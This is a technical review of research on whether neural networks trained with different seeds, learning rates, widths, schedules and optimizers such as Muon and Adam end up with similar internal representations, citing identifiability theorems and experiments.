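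*All or None* shows that language models with the same output probabilities share any linear feature that lies within the effective part of their representations. For example, suppose that a linear classifier on one model's representation of a text can reproduce the model's own answers to "Is the text written in English?" If this feature lies within the effective part, every model with the same output probabilities has it too. The theorem preserves parallel directions only within the effective part, so the step from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model but not in another with identical outputs.

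### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far apart two output distributions are. It is Σ p(y | x) log(p(y | x) / p′(y | x)) for each input x, averaged over inputs. Ordinary training reduces the KL divergence between the data and the model, so one might hope that two well-trained models with a small KL divergence between them would be almost linearly equivalent.

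*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) proves that two models can have nearly identical output distributions without having similar representations. In a two-dimensional example of the construction, the classes form clusters around a circle, each lying in the direction of its own output vector. A second model has the clusters and their output vectors at different places on the circle, so that a class such as trucks has different neighbors. As the output vectors in both models are lengthened, both become almost certain of the right class, so their KL divergence approaches zero. But the clusters stay where they are, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

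In a simulation of this construction, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

The reason is that the second step of the proof uses the log ratios for every output, including very improbable ones. KL divergence gives those outputs almost no weight. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the log ratio differs by 6.9, but this adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence. A language model gives tiny probabilities to most of its vocabulary at every step, so many tokens can differ in this way.

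Nielsen and colleagues also found rearranged clusters in practice when they trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with only two dimensions in the last hidden layer. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run and between automobiles and horses in another. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the runs was only 0.55. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, which is not small. Two dimensions is also unusually few for ten classes, and the clusters might be less likely to end up in different orders with more dimensions.

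### A distance that does guarantee similarity

One remedy is to compare outputs with a measure that counts improbable ones. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) propose a distance based on the variance of differences in log probability and prove that it bounds how dissimilar the representations can be. But their CIFAR-10 models were too far apart by this measure for the bound to be informative.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. The logits are the numbers f(x)·g(y) before the model turns them into probabilities. After centering them so that they sum to zero for each input, the squared logit distance d² is the average over inputs of the squared difference between the two models' logit vectors. The bound is

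mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (M · μ)

where μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. If M = 50, μ = 1 and d² = 5, the mean canonical correlation must be at least 0.9. If the weakest direction has a variance of only 0.1, the same distance guarantees nothing. A feature that barely affects the outputs can therefore differ between two runs without creating much logit distance, which seems right.

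A small KL divergence does imply a small logit distance if neither model ever gives an output a probability below some τ. But the conversion is extremely weak:

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 then only guarantees that d² is below about 23,000. Requiring a minimum probability is equivalent to keeping the vectors f(x) and g(y) bounded. Weight decay limits their size somewhat, but not nearly enough to make this guarantee useful.

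Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. They trained some students to reduce KL divergence and others to reduce logit differences. On a synthetic task with seven classes, all the students matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%, but the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlations were about 0.52 for the KL students and 0.77 for the logit students. On pictures of birds, linear classifiers could recover attributes such as crest color from the logit students but did little better than chance with the KL students.

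Some of the logit students' advantage may come from easier optimization, since on the synthetic and bird datasets they reached a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize that divergence. Even so, the KL students are probably the better guide to independent training runs. Ordinary training data contain labels but no logits, so nothing directly forces two runs to agree on how improbable the unlikely outputs are.

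### Earlier layers

Most interpretability research studies layers well before the last one, and none of these theorems apply to those layers. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to them by adding an assumption about the rest of the network.

Split the network at some layer, and suppose that the later part changes the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + L, whether by stretching or shrinking. If the network's outputs are the same in every run, then the representations at the split agree up to a rigid transformation (a rotation, a reflection, a shift or some combination of these), with an error of at most

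ε = c · √(2L + L²) · Δ

where c and Δ don't depend on the model. The idea is simplest for an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. If the decoder preserves distances exactly, then L = 0. Two runs with the same reconstructions must then have the same distances between their compressed representations, because those distances equal the ones between the reconstructions. Once all the distances agree, only a rigid transformation can still differ.

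This is stronger than linear equivalence, but it places a strong condition on the later layers. The square root is 0.14 when L = 0.01 and 1.73 when L = 1, which allows distances to double or halve. L is presumably large in a classifier's later layers, because they have to bring very different pictures of a cat close together. Nelson and colleagues say that the condition is difficult to test, though they argue that several common regularization methods push networks toward meeting it.

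They tested the prediction on autoencoders for handwritten digits, where they could control the distortion fairly directly. Each unit passed positive values unchanged and multiplied negative ones by a slope α between 0 and 1. For their three-layer decoders, 1 + L is at most 1/α³, which is 1.37 for α = 0.9 and 8 for α = 0.5. They trained pairs of autoencoders from different seeds, and pairs with less distortion matched more closely after the best rigid transformation, as the theory predicts. The slope is therefore a hyperparameter that affects how closely runs with the same setting agree. But a slope near 1 also makes the network nearly linear, and nearly linear networks might agree more for other reasons.

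Nelson and colleagues then compared released models that differed only in their seeds. The errors below are average distances after the best alignment, as a fraction of the representation's diameter.

| Pair | Matching units one to one | Rigid transformation and scaling | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seeds of Pythia-160M, a small language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Two seeds of ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

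In both pairs, allowing a rotation reduced the disagreement much more than then allowing any linear map. So most of the disagreement that a linear map could remove was about which directions represented what, and relatively little was about distances. There is only one pair of each type, so this is suggestive at most.

Independent component analysis (ICA) can undo some of the rotation without comparing the networks. It finds directions along which a layer's activity is as statistically independent as possible. Applying it to each network separately closed 25% of the gap between unit matching and the rigid transformation for Pythia, and 40% for ResNet-18. Individual directions are therefore not entirely arbitrary, even though the outputs don't determine them.

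### How training picks one solution

If many representations give the same outputs, something in the training procedure has to select one of them. Shi and colleagues, whose ordering of similarity tests by strength came up earlier, work out how this happens in a linear autoencoder:

x̂ = WEx

The encoder E turns the input x into a few hidden units, and the decoder W reconstructs the input from them. Replacing E by VE and W by WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V, leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Shi and colleagues assume that the data have a clear set of leading principal components, as many as there are hidden units. Every best solution then keeps exactly those components, and the solutions differ only in V. Any two fully trained runs on the same data are therefore linearly equivalent.

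Under gradient descent with very small steps, the imbalance between the two layers, EEᵀ − WᵀW, stays constant during training, so the random starting weights determine its final value. In one dimension with a single hidden unit, E and W are numbers e and w, and the best solutions have ew = 1. Training then ends at e² = 2 and w² = 1/2 if e² − w² starts at 1.5, and at e² = 1/2 and w² = 2 if it starts at −1.5.

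Suppose two runs each train a network with two hidden units on inputs that vary equally along two directions. One run ends with squared scales of 2 and 1/2 for these directions, and the other ends with 1/2 and 2. The two networks reconstruct every input identically, and all their canonical correlations are 1, but their CKA is only 0.47. The disagreement comes from the starting weights, so more data would not remove it. Shi and colleagues prove that two runs from independent random starts have a CKA below 1 with probability 1, however many examples they train on.

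Weight decay removes this freedom. It adds a penalty λ(‖E‖² + ‖W‖²) to the loss, and for a given product WE the penalty is smallest when the two layers are balanced. In the one-unit case, e² + 1/e² is smallest at e² = 1. All the best solutions then have the same distances among inputs, but V can still be any rotation or reflection, so weight decay doesn't determine what any single unit represents. Forcing W to equal Eᵀ has the same effect, and starting from very small weights has approximately the same effect because the initial imbalance is close to zero.

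### What happened in the tests

Shi and colleagues preregistered their predictions and pass marks, and the main predictions held in linear autoencoders. Without weight decay, 0 of 48 pairs of runs agreed within tolerance at any finite sample size, whether the test used nearest neighbors, distances or CKA. In the infinite-data limit, 0 of 500 pairs agreed. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably on all three measures from 4,096 examples upward. At these sizes, runs kept nearly the same principal components under every training procedure, so even runs with different geometry shared information.

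Shi and colleagues then studied nonlinear networks trained on CIFAR-5m, a very large set of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. The networks ended in a linear head made of two matrices. The first reduced the features to nine numbers, and the second turned those into outputs. They compared these nine numbers rather than an ordinary hidden layer. This is the part of the network that most resembles a linear autoencoder, and agreement there doesn't show that the hundreds of features feeding into it agree.

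With weight decay and 250,000 training images, the nine numbers agreed on both distances and nearest neighbors in all 96 pairs. A second experiment gave the same result with both 25,000 and 250,000 images. Without weight decay, the distances disagreed more than the outputs did, which the theorem attributes to imbalance. Weight decay removed this excess disagreement.

Several other predictions failed:

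- Without weight decay, nearest neighbors were supposed to agree unreliably. At 250,000 images they agreed in 96 of 96 pairs anyway.
- Small starting weights were supposed to work about as well as weight decay. With momentum, the usual practice of averaging recent gradients, they did not.
- Starting the head in balance, or with small weights, was supposed to make distances agree reliably when the head followed small-step gradient descent. It did so in only one of four combinations of starting weights and sample size. A large part of the disagreement remained, and imbalance between the two matrices could not account for it.

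When the head followed small-step gradient descent, the imbalance contributed a measurable amount of disagreement, as the small-step theorem predicts. Under momentum, which that theorem doesn't cover, the imbalance contributed about five times as much. Perhaps the most important failure for the general question is that these networks agreed about which inputs are close together, whereas the theorem for linear autoencoders suggests that runs without weight decay will often disagree even about that. A theory that treats the starting weights as an arbitrary choice of V may overstate how differently real networks turn out.

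### Consequences for hyperparameters

In theory, fully trained runs of the linear autoencoder with weight decay λ agree perfectly on distances between inputs if they share the same λ, but not if their λ differs. The encoder multiplies squared distances along the i-th principal component by 1 − λ/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the variance of the data along that component. For two components with variances of 1 and 0.1, the factors are 0.99 and 0.90 at λ = 0.01, and 0.95 and 0.50 at λ = 0.05. The larger λ therefore makes the weaker component much fainter relative to the stronger one. CKA is almost insensitive to this change, at 0.999 between the two settings on inputs with the same variances.

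The learning rate's effect is less predictable. Large steps and momentum change the imbalance that small steps preserve, so without weight decay they can alter the final distances. With weight decay, every optimizer that reaches a global optimum produces the same distances, so the learning rate should matter only by affecting how close training gets to one. This prediction is fairly clear for a linear autoencoder, but deep networks rarely get close to a global optimum.

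Theory also predicts that the temperature in contrastive learning has almost no effect on the geometry of representations beyond its scale. In contrastive learning, a network learns to recognize which of several examples is the true partner of a given example, and the temperature divides its similarity scores before they become probabilities. Shi and colleagues show that in an idealized version with unlimited data, lowering the temperature shrinks all squared distances by the same factor, so halving the temperature halves them. This happens because smaller differences in similarity now give the same probabilities. CKA between the two settings would therefore be 1.

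No theory covers most of the other choices. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) point out that results of this kind generally assume infinite data and fully converged training. They don't explain the effects of initialization or how a network learns over time, and there are no corresponding results for batch size. Theorems about global optima don't cover learning-rate schedules, which affect only how training approaches the optimum and whether it gets there.

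The exact theorems suggest that hyperparameters shouldn't affect what can be read linearly from the last layer, but they apply only when the networks' outputs are equal. The results on KL divergence show that networks with nearly equal outputs can have very different representations, but not that training tends to produce such networks. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) note that, in practice, representations often seem robust to changes in hyperparameters and optimizers, and that theory doesn't yet explain why. The safest prediction is that runs with different hyperparameters will share much of their linearly readable information, while distances and individual directions are more likely to depend on the hyperparameters.

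## Changing the learning rate, its schedule or the network's width

There is little theory about how the learning rate affects the hidden layers of a real network, so the evidence has to come from training networks and comparing them. In the most direct test, Morcos and colleagues compared 200 image classifiers using projection-weighted CCA, the version that gives more weight to more active directions. The classifiers had identical architectures and trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, but they fell into five clusters that corresponded to their learning rates.

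### Two hundred networks at several learning rates

The networks came from an earlier study by Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. Each had 11 convolutional layers, and they differed only in starting weights, data order and learning rate. For the CCA comparison, Morcos and colleagues used the eighth layer, which has 256 filters, and averaged each filter's activity over the whole image. They computed a distance (one minus the similarity) for each of the 19,900 pairs of networks.

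In a grid of pairwise distances, the networks formed five blocks. Networks in the same block were closer to each other than to networks in other blocks, and one block was far from the other four. All the networks had similar training loss, and many had similar test accuracy, so comparing performance alone would have missed many of these differences.

This is good evidence that networks trained with the same settings were more similar to each other than to networks trained with different settings. Networks in the same cluster had different seeds, so the test includes a baseline for how much networks differ because of the seed alone, which many comparisons lack. CCA can find false matches when a layer has nearly as many units as there are inputs, but that was probably not a problem here, with 256 filters and 50,000 training pictures available.

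The clusters also nearly matched the ones that the earlier study had found by deleting filters. Redundancy alone could explain the deletion result, because a network with several copies of each filter is less affected by deletions than a network with one of each, even if both have the same features. But redundancy would not produce the CCA clusters, because CCA ignores duplicate units.

The design has some serious limits, though. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues varied the learning rate to get networks that generalized to different degrees, and neither paper lists the rates in its training details. The outlying cluster might therefore come from an extreme rate that nobody would use in practice. Differences in generalization could also explain some of the clustering, since networks that generalize well tend to resemble one another more. The distances appear only as a color map, without averages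 within and between clusters, so it is hard to compare the size of the effect with that of changing the seed.

The test also covers only one layer of one architecture, and a CCA distance doesn't identify the features that differ.

### Later sweeps

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, provide indirect support from a different kind of measurement. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with four learning rates, four weight decay values and three seeds, using both plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and AdamW. Every network reached over 99% accuracy on its training data and between 88% and 95% on test data. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer to recognize classes the network had not been trained on, such as those in CIFAR-100.

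Networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ greatly in accuracy on the new classes. If two layers were linearly equivalent, the best linear classifier would do equally well on both, so large differences suggest that some of these layers were not equivalent. This is consistent with the theory, because with ten classes, equal outputs constrain at most 9 dimensions of the last hidden layer, and the new classifier can also use the others.

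Chou and colleagues also measured the effective dimension of each class, which is roughly the number of directions in which its pictures spread out. Networks with lower-dimensional classes tended to do worse on new classes, which the researchers interpret as overspecialization. Their analysis shows that training settings affect the last layer, but it pools learning rates and weight decay values, so it does not show how much of the effect comes from the learning rate. It also does not compare networks in pairs.

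Abel, Steindl and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry*, found much more agreement. They studied three groups of 200 networks, each network with its own combination of learning rate, momentum and weight decay. Among networks that were more than 93% accurate, the distances between the centers of the ten classes were nearly identical, even though the learning rates ranged from 0.005 to 0.15.

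This is not a refutation, for two reasons. First, all the networks in a group had the same initialization, and one group had already been trained on CIFAR-10 and was fine-tuned for only two more passes through the data, so the networks had little opportunity to diverge. Second, the measure is coarse because it uses only the 45 distances between ten class centers. Two networks could have the same 45 distances and still encode different information about the pictures within each class, and a classifier for new categories may need that information.

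### How the learning rate could select features

Li, Wei and Ma argued in 2019 that large and small learning rates lead a network to learn qualitatively different features. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested the idea on data where researchers can tell which of two features a network uses.

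In their Colored MNIST dataset, each picture shows a colored handwritten digit. The color matches the digit in 97.5% of the training pictures and is misleading in the rest, so a network can get most of them right from color alone. On the test set, color is unrelated to the digit, and a network has to use shape. Similarly, MNIST-CIFAR combines an object with a digit that usually predicts it, and Double MNIST combines two digits, only one of which determines the label.

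In the main experiments on these datasets, Barsbey and colleagues trained every network until it classified all the training pictures correctly, using a constant learning rate and no weight decay. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy in each sweep. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, but the lowest and highest accuracies did not necessarily come from the lowest and highest rates.

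| Dataset | Network | Learning rates | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 0.001–0.01 | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |

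These effects are large, at least in the convolutional networks. Two networks trained to perfect accuracy on the same data can rely on different features, one mainly on color and the other mainly on shape. The fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR is a clear exception, although its sweep covered a much narrower range of learning rates.

The proposed mechanism begins with the easy feature. Networks learn color first at any learning rate, so early in training they get the typical pictures right and the exceptions wrong. A large learning rate also makes the weights and logits grow quickly, which makes the network very confident in its mistakes. With two classes, multiplying the logits by k gives losses of about

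exception: log(1 + exp(kβ))  typical picture: log(1 + exp(−kα))

where β is the margin by which the network prefers the wrong answer on an exception, and α is the margin by which it prefers the right answer on a typical picture.

For example, suppose there are 39 typical pictures for each exception and both margins are 1. At k = 1, the exception has a loss of 1.31 and each typical picture has a loss of 0.31, so the exception contributes about 10% of the total. At k = 5, the losses are 5.01 and 0.007, so the exception contributes 95% and the network trains almost entirely on the pictures where color gives the wrong answer. At a small learning rate this pressure is weaker, so the network can keep using color and memorize the exceptions.

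Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from exceptions during training. This supports the mechanism, but the correlation is across learning rates, so large steps might have affected accuracy in some other way.

The mechanism also applies to batch size and momentum. In a separate comparison using ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% across learning rates, from 68% to 90% across batch sizes and from 68% to 91% across momentum values. It is unsurprising that all three matter, since they all affect how far or how noisily the weights move.

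It is less clear whether the networks encode different features or just use them differently. A network that relies on color might still represent shape in its last hidden layer. Barsbey and colleagues measured how much more strongly each unit in that layer responded to one digit than to the others. On Colored MNIST, the average selectivity of ResNet-18's units ranged from 0.38 to 0.63, depending on the learning rate.

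However, Morcos and colleagues had found in their ablation study that selectivity is a poor guide to how much a unit matters. Deleting the more selective filters in their CIFAR-10 networks tended to do less damage. The selectivity results show that the layer changed, but training a linear classifier to read shape from each network would better test whether the information was missing.

Ordinary datasets have no labeled shortcut, but backgrounds can act as one. Barsbey and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at higher learning rates relied less on the background, according to a method that estimates each pixel's contribution to the network's decision. Their example pictures show a stark contrast but probably exaggerate the typical difference, because they chose them from pictures that more than 75% of the high-rate networks and fewer than 25% of the low-rate ones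 classified correctly.

### Schedules

If a high learning rate matters mainly because it stops a network from settling on an easy feature, it may be needed only early in training. Barsbey and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell to 0.001 by a chosen step. Lowering the rate by step 1,000, or two passes through the training set with batches of 100 pictures, still gave almost the full effect on final test accuracy. Two schedules that share their first few thousand steps might therefore produce similar features even if they decay differently, but this experiment measured accuracy, not features.

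Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, examined three common learning rate schedules for language models. Step decay cuts the learning rate abruptly at fixed points, cosine decay lowers it smoothly, and warmup-stable-decay holds it constant for a long stretch before lowering it. They tracked the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along different directions. They divided these values by their sum to get a profile that doesn't depend on the matrix's overall size.

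The profile settled early, while the weights were still far from their final values. In GPT-2 Small, the profile changed rapidly for about the first 1,000 steps, as the loss fell from about 10 to 4, and then changed very slowly. Under step decay, the learning rate fell tenfold at steps 10,200 and 15,300. Each time, the amount the profile changed per step dropped sharply and the loss began falling again. With warmup-stable-decay, the change per step shrank steadily once the decay began at step 3,650. A LLaMA model with 0.5 billion parameters behaved similarly under cosine decay, though without abrupt changes.

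Some of this is almost automatic, because smaller steps change the weights less. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified transformer, the amount the profile moves per step eventually falls below a bound proportional to η/‖W‖, the learning rate divided by the size of the weight matrix. Lowering η directly tightens this bound.

The profile also doesn't identify which features a matrix responds to. A matrix that doubles its first input and leaves its second unchanged has the same singular values, 2 and 1, as a matrix that does the reverse. Two networks could therefore have identical profiles but very different features. Zhang and colleagues followed each run over time and did not compare features between schedules, so their study can't show whether the choice of schedule changes what a network represents.

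### Small disturbances early in training

The first few steps also matter for another reason. In *The Butterfly Effect*, the disturbed and undisturbed copies train on exactly the same batches, so any difference between the finished networks must come from the disturbance.

Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to send two copies of a ResNet-20 to different solutions on CIFAR-10. The main test is the loss barrier, the largest rise in loss above the average of the losses at the two ends, measured along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. A high barrier means that averaging the two networks' weights would produce a network that performs badly. The same changes had a much smaller effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes as large as 10% of the scale of the initial weights produced any barrier.

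Reordering the units to match the two copies did not lower the barriers, so the copies were probably not the same network with its units shuffled. Their last hidden layers also differed more when the disturbance was earlier or larger, as measured by a version of CKA.

Hyperparameter studies therefore need several runs at each setting, even if they use the same seeds across settings. Suppose two runs share a seed but use learning rates of 0.1 and 0.1001. Their weights differ slightly after the first step, when training is most sensitive, so they could end up at different solutions even if the learning rate has no systematic effect on features.

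The hyperparameters also changed how sensitive training was. A warm-up ten times longer, batches four times larger, or a wider, shallower network made the copies more alike, while Adam and weight decay made them less alike. Even the wider network with the longer warm-up had barriers when the disturbance came at the start. These results suggest that a gentler start can make runs with the same setting more similar. But the copies had the same starting weights, and runs from independent seeds might respond differently.

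### Width and depth

Width more consistently affects how similar networks trained with the same settings are. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks at 13 widths, from a quarter of the usual number of filters to seven times as many. Wider networks resembled each other much more in their final convolutional layer. Larger layers don't explain this result, because the comparison always used 128 filters from each network, and any remaining bias from this sampling should have made the wide networks look less alike.

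Kornblith and colleagues found the same trend with CKA, and early layers needed fewer channels than later ones to reach high similarity. Nguyen and colleagues compared networks with different widths, depths and seeds, and found that wide networks don't agree everywhere. In long runs of layers with one dominant component, even networks that differed only in their seed could have dissimilar representations. Layers outside those runs were often similar across architectures.

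Wide networks might agree because they learn the same useful features, or because training changes them less. In a wide random layer, the similarity between two inputs is an average over many units, and its random variation shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width, so going from 100 units to 10,000 cuts it about tenfold. Two very wide networks can therefore place inputs at nearly the same distances from each other before training. If training then barely changes their features, they will still agree at the end. Morcos and colleagues mention this infinite-width limit as a possible connection, and *The Butterfly Effect* suggests it as a reason the wide, shallow network was more stable.

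Sampling 128 filters removes the direct benefit of averaging over a wider final layer, but that layer still receives more predictable input from wide earlier layers. Adding units while leaving the other hyperparameters alone also changes both the width and how strongly the network learns features. To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to rescale the initialization and learning rate with width so that features move equally far from their random start in every network. If wide networks still agreed more, that would be much stronger evidence about learned features.

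Accuracy also complicates the comparison. Morcos and colleagues found that more accurate networks were more similar to each other, with a correlation of −0.96 between test accuracy and CCA distance across pairs of networks. They compared the layer closest to the output, so part of this similarity may come simply from the networks giving the same answers.

Large networks can be more similar within a setting without being less affected by other hyperparameters. On Colored MNIST, accuracy varied with the learning rate by about 3 percentage points in the fully connected network, 23 in ResNet-18 and 31 in ResNet-50. Barsbey and colleagues note that this range widens as the networks become more expressive. This evidence is only suggestive, because the networks differ in more than size.

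### Many settings, similar predictions

The strongest evidence that hyperparameters matter little comes from networks' predictions. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, with several architectures, three optimizers and different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay values, data augmentation and seeds. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave them 151,407 sets of predictions.

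A network's predictions on the 50,000 training pictures can vary in 450,000 dimensions, since each picture has ten class probabilities that sum to 1. Mao and colleagues measured the distance between two networks as

d = −(1/N) · Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) · qₙ(c))

where pₙ(c) and qₙ(c) are the probabilities that the networks give to class c for picture n, and N is the number of pictures. They then looked for a small number of dimensions that would preserve these distances. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure, and 50 captured 98%. Three dimensions still captured 63% on test pictures.

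They compared whole training runs by matching networks on progress instead of training time. Progress measures how far predictions have moved from equal probabilities for every class toward the correct labels. Architecture explained most of the remaining differences between runs, followed by optimization method. Runs with different learning rates and batch sizes followed very similar paths, and a large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one, only faster.

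This result is compatible with the learning-rate clusters because Mao and colleagues compared outputs, while Morcos and colleagues compared a hidden layer. Networks that reach zero training error must also make nearly the same predictions on the training pictures, whatever features they use. On Colored MNIST, for example, one network could use shape while another used color and memorized the exceptions. Their training predictions would be almost the same because both would be close to the correct labels.

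Test pictures are a better check, but ordinary test sets contain the same shortcuts as the training data. A network that relies on backgrounds in CIFAR-10 will usually be tested on the same kinds of backgrounds. Its reliance on them would show up only on unusual pictures, or when someone used its features for a new task, as Chou and colleagues did.

Like KL divergence, the distance measure also gives little weight to improbable classes, so two networks can make similar predictions by this measure without having linearly equivalent representations.

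Even so, Mao and colleagues' result suggests that the learning rate probably has a limited effect on ordinary classification. If networks trained at different rates used completely different features to recognize CIFAR-10 classes, they would probably learn the pictures in noticeably different orders, and mostly they didn't. More plausibly, they share most of the features they need for typical pictures and differ in features that aren't needed to classify those pictures.

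## Changing the optimizer or the weight decay

The optimizer could matter more for features than the learning rate does, because it changes the relative sizes of the steps as well as their overall length. Pascanu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions and We Should Leverage This* that researchers should choose optimizers for the kind of solution they lead to as well as for speed.

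There is good evidence that different optimizers can produce networks that reach about the same loss but compute different functions. It is less clear that those networks contain different features, because many of the results are also consistent with the networks having the same features at different strengths.

### How each optimizer treats strong and weak directions

Let W be a layer's weight matrix, G the gradient of the loss with respect to it, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. M is a running average of G, and V is a running average of its squared entries. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the rules that Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, compare are:

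| Optimizer | Update |
|---|---|
| SGD | W ← W − ηG |
| Adam | W ← W − ηM / (√V + ε), entry by entry |
| AdamW | W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηM / (√V + ε), entry by entry |
| Muon | W ← W − ηPQᵀ, where M = PΣQᵀ |

Muon is the newest of the four, and developers of large language models such as DeepSeek-V4 have adopted it because it trains models quickly. It uses a singular value decomposition, which splits M into perpendicular directions and lists their strengths in Σ. It then discards Σ, so every direction gets a step of the same size. In practice Muon approximates this calculation, and another optimizer usually trains the embeddings and the output layer.

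For example, suppose the gradient is a matrix with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). Its strong direction, in which all four weights move together, has strength 10. Its weak direction, in which the two diagonal weights move one way and the other two move the opposite way, has strength 0.1. SGD moves 100 times as far in the strong direction as in the weak one. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size, so all four entries become 1. The strong direction then has strength 2 and the weak one has strength 0. Muon's step is the identity matrix, which has strength 1 in both directions.

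If the gradient were a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1, Adam would equalize the two directions just as Muon does. Adam evens out the step sizes of individual weights, which helps a weak direction only if it lies mostly in weights that stronger directions barely use.

### Learning features in order or all at once

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, examine how Muon affects the order of learning. They begin with a two-layer linear network that starts from very small weights. Gradient descent learns the components of the data one at a time, strongest first, and a component of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. A simplified Muon, without momentum, learns all the components at the same rate, so that after time t it has learned a component of strength s up to min(t², s).

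With two components of strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes about four times as long to learn the weaker one as the stronger one. Simplified Muon learns both at the same rate until it finishes the weaker one at t = 1, then finishes the stronger one at t = 2. Gradient descent therefore passes through a simpler solution before reaching the full one. This is a form of simplicity bias, the tendency to fit simple functions before complex ones, and Muon lacks it.

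Both methods eventually reach the same function, so the order makes no lasting difference in this linear network. It could matter in a nonlinear network, where learning one feature well may remove most of the error that would have led the network to learn another.

Dragutinović and colleagues trained one small convolutional network with SGD and another with Muon. Each training picture contained a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position also gave the digit's label, so either feature was enough to classify every picture. They tested both networks on pictures where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. The SGD network mostly used the digit to classify these pictures, while the Muon network mostly used the pixel. Training for 100 passes through the data instead of 10 did not appear to change which feature the SGD network used.

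Linear classifiers trained on either network's last hidden layer recovered both the digit and the pixel perfectly. The learning-rate experiments on colored digits lacked this test. The perfect recovery suggests that the two optimizers led to the same two features, but with different strengths. The comparison appears to use only one run per optimizer, though, so it doesn't show how much the balance between the features would vary between seeds.

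Muon's preference for the pixel does not extend to misleading features in general. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, SGD's simplicity bias began to favor it, and Muon then did better than SGD on pictures containing only the digit. The same happened when only 90% or 95% of the training pictures contained the pixel. SGD seems to favor whichever feature is stronger in the data, which helps only if the researcher wants the network to use that feature.

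### Failing to learn a shared representation

A second experiment provides better evidence of different features. Dragutinović and colleagues gave a linear network seven input sources and seven output sources, connected through one hidden layer of 64 units. Each input source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the task was always to map a number to the same output vector. They trained the network on only 14 of the 49 pairs of sources.

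SGD learned a shared representation of the four numbers that also worked on pairs left out of training. Its hidden weight matrix had a rank of about 4, the minimum needed to solve the task. Simplified Muon fitted the training pairs equally well but failed on most of the others. Its hidden matrix used many more directions, apparently because the network had memorized the pairs separately. Only the SGD network had a representation of "the number 3" that all sources shared, so the two networks differed in more than the strength of their features.

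Under gradient descent, a shared pathway receives gradients from every pair of sources, so it grows faster than a pathway that serves only one pair. Muon gives both pathways steps of the same size, so the shared pathway no longer grows faster.

Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar gap in a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers. The training sequences moved forward by one, two or three places, or backward by one or three. The transformer could also count backward by two when trained with SGD, but not with Muon, Adam or AdamW. SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers switched the loss to cross-entropy, which is standard for language models, or added either layer normalization or the feedforward layers that normal transformers have. The result is therefore weak evidence about large language models.

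### Muon's features on photographs and web text

Ruan and colleagues found the opposite ranking on more realistic tasks. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 (a convolutional network) and ViT-S (a transformer), on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. They also trained GPT-2-style language models with 124 million and 354 million parameters on web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer and used three seeds for every model except the larger language model, which they trained once per optimizer.

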